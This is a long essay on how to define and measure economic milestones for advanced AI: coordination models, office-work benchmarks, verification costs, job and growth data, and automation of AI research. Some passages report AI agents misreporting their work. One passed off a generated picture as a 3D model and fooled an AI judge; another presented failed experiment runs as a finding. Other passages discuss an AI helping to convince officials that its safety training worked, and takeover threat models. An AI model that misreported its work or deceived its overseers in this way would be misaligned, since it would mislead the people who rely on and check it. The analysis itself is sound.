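The formula for a firm's best size doesn't include competence. If every worker became twice as skilled, a firm of six would produce twice as much, but six would still be the best size. By contrast, raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.9 nearly triples the best size. Above 1, there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive without limit.

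People probably can't get above 1, because their attention is limited, they lose information when they hand work over, and they have careers of their own to think about. Copies of one AI model might do better, because they can pass on all their work in full and pursue the same goal, but so far they don't. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents on a problem raises output by only about 40–60%, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually specialise, which suggests that better rules, not just better models, can help a group work together.

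In the model, a team can also beat an AI that is better than each of its members. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A product needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of a team's two average scores, which heavily penalizes weakness in either. Each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat everyone in a test of individuals but lose to the team if both coordinated equally well. In a note announcing the paper, Imas called the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object" for this reason.

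If firm size made no difference to output per worker, the model would give the same output and wages as the task-based models economists usually use, and a task count would be enough. When coordination matters, a task count can be badly misleading. In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at each of 100 tasks, and people won't work for less than 60% of what a copy of the AI costs. No firm would hire them for their task skills alone, since they do half as much for more than half the price. But they coordinate better, with a score of 0.95, and by the paper's formula firms keep employing some of them until the AI's score reaches about 0.88, even though AI is better at all 100 tasks the whole time.

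### An economy of fourteen workers

Imas and colleagues use an invented economy to show what could happen to jobs and pay. It has six coders and six writers, with the task scores above and a coordination score of 0.75, and two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. Anyone can earn 0.25 by staying out of these firms, and each copy of the AI costs 1 to run.

Without AI, the twelve specialists produce the most in two mixed teams of six, which make a total of 165 units, compared with 159 for a single firm of twelve. Adding a coordinator to each team raises total output to 182. The coordinators would come last in any test of individual skill and would earn 0.70 each working alone, but they earn 2.41 each in a team.

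The paper then adds AI and defines four regimes:

- **Minimal AGI** at least matches the average person, tested alone, in competence and coordination. It doesn't beat the best person at every task, and its coordination is below 1.
- **Supercompetent AI** beats every person at every task, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- **Supercooperative AI** has a coordination above 1 but doesn't beat the best person at every task.
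- **Superintelligent AI** beats every person at every task and in coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

| | AI's score at each task | AI's coordination | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
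| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

With minimal AGI, nobody loses a job, but specialists' pay falls by 30%, even though the AI is less than a fifth as good at coding as a coder. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like, so they expand until the price of the product falls from 0.30 to about 0.20, the cost of making it with AI. The specialists' work is then worth less, although they are as good at it as before.

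Whether the specialists are poorer depends on what they buy. Because the product is a third cheaper, specialists who spent all their pay on it could buy about 4% more than before. If they spent it all on rent, and rents hadn't changed, they would be 30% worse off. A milestone based on wages therefore has to specify which prices to adjust wages for.

The table also shows that AI can beat people at every task without putting anyone out of work. Under supercompetent AI, all fourteen still have jobs, and the coordinators earn more than the specialists because they help large numbers of very capable AI copies work together. Supercooperative AI is no better at coding or writing than minimal AGI, but it makes about half of the coordinators' work unnecessary. In a large enough market, its advantage grows with size until a single giant firm does nearly all the production. The paper notes that regulation,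 competition between AI providers and capacity limits would probably prevent this.

People keep their jobs in most of these cases partly because they will work for as little as 0.25. In another run, Imas and colleagues raised that minimum to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They fixed the AI's score at 4 for both tasks and gradually raised its coordination from 0.80. At first all twelve specialists had jobs, because a person in a balanced team of six produced 13.8 units and an AI copy produced less. Better coordination let AI copies work in larger firms, and at about 0.85 a copy in a firm of eleven also produced 13.8 units. Just past that point AI was cheaper, so all the firms staffed only by people closed and all twelve specialists lost their jobs.

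The AI had not become better at coding or writing, so a benchmark for those tasks would have shown the same score before and after the specialists lost their jobs.

Job losses can also be gradual. When the AI's coordination was fixed at 0.96 and its task scores rose from 3 to 3.3 instead, a firm that already employed both people and AI steadily cut its specialists from 4.6 to none. Pay stayed at 1 because that was already the minimum. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, and the minimal AGI case fits that. But once pay has reached the least that people will accept, any further losses have to come from jobs.

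These results follow from the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts. The economists chose the number of workers, their scores and the prices, and they describe the formula for output as a little ad hoc. Unlike real firms, firms in the model can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price and reorganise without delay or expense. The sudden loss of twelve jobs shows that a small improvement in coordination could have a large effect under some conditions, but it gives no reason to expect this in a particular year or to think that the 0.85 figure applies outside the example.

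### Choosing the unit

A task is the easiest unit to test, and it works well when people can hand over one piece of work and check the result. Forecasters who want to know when AI will replace whole teams could instead forecast the year when firms without human workers first supply, say, 10% of a market such as bookkeeping. To win customers, these firms would have to coordinate their AI agents, correct mistakes and decide what to sell. Measuring their market share would not require listing every task or imagining how existing firms would perform without their workers.

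A milestone based on firms that run without workers needs a rule about contractors. A firm with no employees and $1 million in revenue is not run by machines if it pays $600,000 of that to freelancers. The milestone also needs to allow for owners and directors, whom the law may require to be human. It should measure the market share of such firms rather than the first success, because one company might run a firm without workers at a loss for publicity.

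Cotra's thresholds are better suited to questions about a whole sector, such as whether AI research could continue without researchers. They are hard to measure, because no company will dismiss all its staff as an experiment, but ordinary interruptions could give rough evidence. If an AI company's research slowed by 40% during a week when its models were offline, and by 30% during a week when its staff were on holiday, that would be a sign of parity over a week. It would be weak evidence of parity over a year, because the staff would have left instructions before their holiday and would return to fix whatever broke.

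For a student choosing a profession, a forecast should estimate when pay in that occupation will change, adjusted for the cost of living, as well as when AI will be able to do the work. In the economy of fourteen workers, employment stayed at 100% under minimal AGI while specialists' pay fell by almost a third. A future coder could not have foreseen that fall from a count of jobs or a threshold such as parity.

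## How close is AI to these milestones in late 2026?

In OpenAI's GDPval test, AI can now do many well-specified office tasks at least as well as a professional, but it still fails almost four in five freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where it has to deliver the whole job. Both tests are based on paid work.

### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. They are each sector's highest-earning occupations among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital, and workers in them earn $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list.

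For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared an AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work at least as good. The comparisons weren't always blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects worth $143,991 in total, mostly work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

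| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 21.25% (Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) divides the 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties. Experts therefore preferred the AI's work more than twice as often as the professional's, which is well past parity on these tasks. The figure is old for this field, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

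GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure whether the AI did at least as well as a professional, so a stricter standard doesn't explain the much lower scores on the index. The main difference is the type of work. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, which language models do well. Evaluators for the index have to judge work in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues leaned towards work that people can see or hear and left out back-end programming, which AI does much better. One project is to animate a set of earbuds, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain". Early agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

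Later results suggest that the length of the freelance projects, which Brand and Burnham also pointed to, matters little. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that AI did no worse on the longer ones. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

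Neither score measures the share of remote work that AI can do, because both benchmarks exclude some of that work. GDPval excludes tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on unwritten knowledge. It also provides all the context for each task, which an employee often has to find. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves a client or a team.

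### How much of the improvement is real?

Scale Labs lists a score of 21.25% for Opus 5.5, or 51 accepted projects out of 240, one more than GPT-6 Astra. When the benchmark launched, the best agent had six projects accepted.

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour in total and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a budget of $30 per project. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. Their budget was $50, or $150 for Anthropic's expensive Fable 5. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had the same conditions except for the smaller budget, scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, compared with 15.8% for Fable 5. Better models therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

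The score also depends on whether it measures the number of projects completed or their value. The six projects that Manus completed at launch were 2.5% of all projects but only 1.2% of the total value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but the ones Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more.

A broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that progress has been gradual. In over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, AI improved continuously across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. This is some evidence that a new general model won't abruptly take over an occupation. But the study included only tasks that language models could address, so it can't show what will happen when AI learns to do the rest.

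### Trying to automate one's own job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even an expensive benchmark like GDPval is a poor early sign of automation. Researchers need to grade benchmarks quickly and repeatedly, so they choose clean tasks with a clear end, whereas real work is messy. As evidence, the article notes that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained small. That alone doesn't prove the point, since slow adoption would produce the same pattern.

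The article's proposed alternative is more persuasive. People in many occupations would pick a few tasks they regularly do, have AI attempt them, and judge the results as they would a colleague's work. Its author, Anson Ho, tried this with three of his own tasks and AI failed them all:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for the *GATE* model | It worked, but with wrong figures and missing features | Late 2027 |
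| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | So many small errors that he would rather start again | Around the end of 2028 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Copied some of the text but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho found writing an article easier than building the interface, but expected AI to take longer to learn to write the article. He also didn't expect to lose his job once AI could do all three, because he would move on to other tasks. If AI wrote better questions for a podcast, for example, his colleagues would still need to think of good follow-ups during the recording.

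Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only at 100%, so it would have rejected or sent back the same work from a human employee. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

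In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee.

These tests are more realistic than GDPval but cover only one research organisation. They could also understate progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If they keep dropping tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score could stay at 65% even as AI does more of the organisation's work. A forecaster would need to keep those tasks in the test.

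### What an acceptable result costs

AI's work is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. In November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on a broad index of benchmarks at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The leading models also completed GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

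But cheap attempts don't guarantee the acceptable work an employer needs. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every freelance project, with 15.8% of its work acceptable, each acceptable project would have cost $949 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The $949 is an upper limit on the cost of running Fable 5, because many projects cost less than the cap, but it leaves out the cost of finding the acceptable ones.

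Checking the AI's work can take up much of the time that AI saves. Experts needed more than an hour for each GDPval comparison, on tasks that take seven hours. Suppose an employee spends one hour checking the AI's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task herself. If a share *p* of the AI's work is acceptable, she spends an average of 1 + 7 × (1 − *p*) hours per task.

| Share of AI work that is acceptable | Average time per task | Time saved |
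|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 hours | None |
| 47.6% | 4.7 hours | 33% |
| 74% | 2.8 hours | 60% |
| 100% | 1 hour | 86% |

Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements and also found that AI could save time and money. An AI can therefore be worth using long before it is reliable enough to work alone. But the table assumes the employee catches every bad result, which is optimistic because experts often disagree about quality.

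Workers already bear some of this cost. The Semafor article *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty per cent had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that they or a colleague had to redo. The organisations estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000.

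### Could checking become the limit?

In the last row of the table, the AI never makes a mistake, yet the employee still spends an hour on each task. Making the AI faster or cheaper wouldn't reduce that hour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, argues that much of the economy will be like this, with growth limited by people's capacity to verify what AI has done.

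Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper divides work into four zones, and the table adds invented examples of each.

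| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": matching invoices to orders | "Runaway risk": a ten-year investment plan |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan": repairing a roof | "Pure tacit": raising a company's morale |

They use this to explain why AI spread first in chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, where people can judge the results in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a firm may profit from using AI that nobody has checked while other people bear some of the damage when it goes wrong. They also expect expertise to become scarcer. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing it, so firms that automate junior jobs will train fewer people who can check the AI later.

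Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that an AI used to check another AI's work may share its blind spots. The Center for AI Safety found evidence of a related problem with the AI judge it built for the Remote Labor Index. It calibrated the judge on earlier models so that it accepted about as many projects as people did, but the judge accepted far too many projects from newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
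|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D file in the right program, and AI agents still operate such programs badly.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, though, and agents produced better work when a second AI criticised their drafts. AI checking can therefore be useful even where it isn't good enough to replace people. In some fields, it is already excellent. Computers can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, and in the physics calculations described earlier, AI's answers led experts to find mistakes in their own. A firm can also check a sample of routine work, such as 50 invoices out of every 1,000,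 if occasional errors do little harm.

So verification will probably limit AI most in work where quality is a matter of judgment, or where errors are expensive or take years to appear. Catalini, Hui and Wu's broader conclusion depends on AI remaining poor at checking such work, and its progress at doing the work is some reason to doubt that it will. For now, any estimate of what AI can feasibly do should include the cost of checking its output.

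### How much work has moved to AI?

In August 2026, Epoch AI published a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, run with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said AI now did work that they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. This is better evidence of automation than a count of users, because it concerns work that people used to do.

It still doesn't show that AI does a fifth of all work. If each of those workers had handed over two hours of a 40-hour week, AI would have taken over 1% of working time (20% × 5%). The colleague who used to do the work may also have moved to something else. Overall use of AI is much higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year more in value from these tools than they pay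 for them, but that includes any use, such as planning a holiday or writing a poem.

AI companies' revenue shows that customers are willing to pay for AI. Fortune reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year before. Together that is a rate of about $108 billion a year, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

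The combined revenue of $108 billion equals 3.6% of the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn, but the share of their work that AI has automated could be lower or higher. It could be lower because many customers pay for AI that helps them do their jobs without replacing anyone. It could be higher because AI may do a task for less than a worker's pay. If it did so for a tenth of the pay, $108 billion would buy work that used to cost more than $1 trillion. Revenue can also fall while AI does just as much work. If a company halves its price and its customers don't use any more AI, its revenue halves.

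### Jobs

There is no sign of mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year. That is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. The true number could be higher, because companies don't always give a reason for job cuts, or lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales to make them sound better to investors.

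AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement across the workforce. These findings are compatible with low unemployment. If, hypothetically, such workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would amount to less than 0.4% of all jobs. Some of the people affected would also have found other work or stayed in education.

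A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. AI may have had different effects in Canada and the United States, or the American gap may partly reflect something else that affected the exposed occupations. A fall in hiring also takes time to reduce employment. The evidence so far supports concern about young people starting out in exposed occupations, but it isn't strong enough to show how much of their difficulty AI has caused.

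Pay can also fall without any change in employment figures, as it did in the economy of fourteen workers before anyone lost a job. To detect this, economists would need to compare the pay of people doing the same work before and after AI became able to do it.

### Growth

Official statistics may understate American growth. Epoch AI estimates that they miss about 0.3 percentage points a year because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States from designing chips that other companies make. By 2028 the gap could reach 2 points, enough to affect some milestones. If official growth were then 3.5%, a forecast of growth above 5% would be correct after this adjustment but wrong by the published figures.

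Even the corrected growth rate wouldn't show that AI was doing people's work. The missing income comes from selling chips, and a country can earn a lot from chips before the buyers have automated anything. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment also adds to GDP, even if the data centres later stand idle. According to Epoch AI, this investment doubled to 1.4% of American GDP by early 2026. Evidence of automation would have to come from the firms that use AI, for example if they produced more with the same staff and equipment.

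### Where AI stands on each measure

The available data can rule out the most demanding milestones but not settle the ones based on a majority of work.

| Measure | What it requires | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, measured by wages | AI can do more than half of paid work | Probably not met, but nobody has measured it |
| Karnofsky's jobs criterion | The same for the work of 2016, by jobs or wages | Probably not met, for the same reasons |
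| Nilsson's employment test | A fraction of jobs, with no threshold | Unknown, since the tests cover tasks and projects |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Employers would hire AI for half of jobs, weighted by money | Unknown without large hiring trials |
| Fully remote jobs | AI can do 99% of them | Not met |
| Davidson's scale | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, by value | Below 100%, possibly above 20% |
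| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Not met |
| Firms without workers | A share of a market, such as 10% | Unknown |
| Sectors without people | Adequacy, parity or supremacy | Unknown for most sectors |
| OpenAI's reported profit threshold | About $100 billion in total | Not met by past profit |
| Economic growth | 5%, 10% or 20–30% a year, depending on the forecaster | Not met |

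"Probably not met" for the charter is a judgment rather than a measurement. The 44 occupations in GDPval account for less than a third of the more than $10 trillion that American employers pay in wages each year. Even if AI could do everything in those occupations, it would need to do a lot of the remaining work to reach half of all wages, and much of the remaining work is physical. AI still fails most freelance projects and most of the tasks at Epoch AI, although these are the kind of computer work that should be easiest for AI.

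Davidson's 20% mark is harder to judge. GDPval suggests that AI has passed it, if the self-contained tasks it tests make up a large part of cognitive work. Epoch AI's results suggest that much of an office job is harder to hand over to AI. Nobody knows how to weight these two kinds of evidence, because nobody has measured how much of the wage bill pays for each kind of task.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by adding to data they already collect. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each GDPval task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage in the occupation. If they also recorded how often such tasks come up at work, and what share of working time goes to other work, they could start to estimate how much of the pay in GDPval's 44 occupations goes to work that AI can do.

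## Do economic milestones come too late to serve as a warning?

Growth figures come out months after the growth they measure, and the growth itself may come years after the AI that causes it. Anyone hoping to prevent a disaster needs an earlier signal. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raised this objection to growth-based definitions of transformative AI, including Cotra's.

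### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that people who worry about AI risk should forecast the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. It could come long before any catastrophe, perhaps on the day a company deploys an AI whose goals conflict with people's. He expects a gradual loss of influence rather than a single decisive day. His argument has three steps:

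1. Faster growth is an effect of AI progress. Certain abilities cause it, after a delay.
2. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI progress, but possibly of different abilities and after a different delay.
3. The two will come at about the same time only if both the abilities and the delays are closely linked. Anyone who uses growth as a stand-in for the point of no return has to show that they are.

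The delay between an AI ability appearing and its effects can matter more than the order in which abilities appear. Suppose AI that could transform offices and factories exists in 2028, but firms take five years to install it, so economic growth doesn't rise until 2033. AI that could help a small group seize power arrives later, in 2030, but the group needs only one year to use it. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before growth rises.

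Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the second delay might be shorter. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than workers in many jobs, and firms have to build factories and compete with established rivals. But a political faction could rely on a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI whose safety training had failed might not need to seize power, only to help persuade officials that the training had worked, which many respected people would already be saying. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret, or AI-written persuasion might damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on safety rules.

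His historical comparison is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. For many conquered peoples, the point of no return had passed at least 150 years before growth statistics would have shown anything unusual. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

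Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and one weakness is that dangerous and profitable abilities may be more closely linked in AI than ships and steam engines were. Ships and guns made the conquests possible, while steam engines and factories raised growth later. Today the same general models write software, solve physics problems and fill in forms. His partial answer is that if all the important abilities arrive together, events will probably move too fast for growth to serve as a warning.

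Kokotajlo also answers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some growth should come first. He thinks noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. Forecasters therefore can't assume that growth will rise early enough to serve as a warning, although these arguments don't show that the disaster would come first. Kokotajlo says it could come years after growth rises.

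### Automation of AI research

Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to use an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research. AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress, including progress towards dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement or RSI. If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to AI, its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and the company has less and less time to check that each new model is safe.

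Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much more research the next generation needs. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, but the next takes 1.5 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each generation then takes three-quarters as long as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2). If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes just under 7. Any number of generations would fit into 48 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.75)), though in practice some resource would run out first. If each generation raised research speed by only 20%, the next would take 1.25 times as long (1.5 ÷ 1.2), and progress would slow down even with AI doing the research.

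Nobody knows how strong the AI self-improvement loop really is. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Research automation is also hard to date. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that it probably won't happen as one recognisable event, and that almost all of it will happen out of public view. Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe it had reached that point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's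 Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. So even a milestone designed as a warning may pass months before outsiders hear of it.

### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI's main effects will lie outside research. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth, to public and private research and development. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that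 replaced ordinary workers would be worth far more than AI that replaced researchers.

They also expect research to be hard to automate. Of 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials or running complicated studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most ordinary jobs. Workers and voters would then have plenty of warning, because they would see several waves of job losses before AI transformed science.

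Their third argument concerns the feedback loop. AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require computing power. If a company automated its researchers but couldn't get more chips, computing power would become the bottleneck. The ceiling formula for automated tasks can be used to estimate this limit, after adjusting it because displaced researchers can't be converted into chips. If research spending is split equally between people and computing, unlimited free researchers would raise research output by at most a factor of 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

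| Elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing | Most that research could speed up |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and say the same value in AI research would stop a runaway loop before software became ten times as efficient. If only researchers' effort mattered, they would consider such a loop about as likely as not.

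Someone who shares Kokotajlo's concern about control could accept most of these figures and still prefer to track research, because the figures measure economic value, and a technology that accounts for only a fifth of growth can still account for most of the danger. Medical scientists are also a poor guide to AI researchers, because they have to do physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Even the ceiling at σ = 0.7 is worrying, since research at five times its normal speed would leave very little time to check each new model.

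Erdil and Barnett could reply that AI research still requires managing long projects and working with other people, and that an AI able to do those things could also do many office jobs. That is a good reason to expect visible changes before research is fully automated. But the loop could speed up well before then, and AI companies adopt new models sooner than other firms do. So far the order looks closer to what Kokotajlo feared. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while employment statistics showed no widespread displacement of workers.

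### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The most detailed figures on research automation come from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

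These are real tasks, which makes them better evidence than most benchmarks. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers had stopped delegating tasks the agents would probably fail, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents. A 46% success rate is also far from reliable. Naam estimates from the same data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google.

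The figures also don't show how much faster OpenAI's research is going. Agents could complete half of all tasks while progress depended on the other half. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said their main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

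OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If they meant it, the agents were worth more to them than a third of their colleagues but less than all of them, which puts AI research at OpenAI short of Cotra's parity. (People may be reluctant to recommend their own team's dismissal, even hypothetically.)

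Two tests in which agents worked alone were much less favourable to AI. In one, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, but the best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained only about 1.5% and 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so their small gains don't show how they would do on a fresh problem.

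In the other test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, so the rejections are somewhat weaker evidence against the agents than they seem.

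A company could still speed up greatly if people supplied the ideas and AI did the rest. METR looked for such a speed-up during 11 weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

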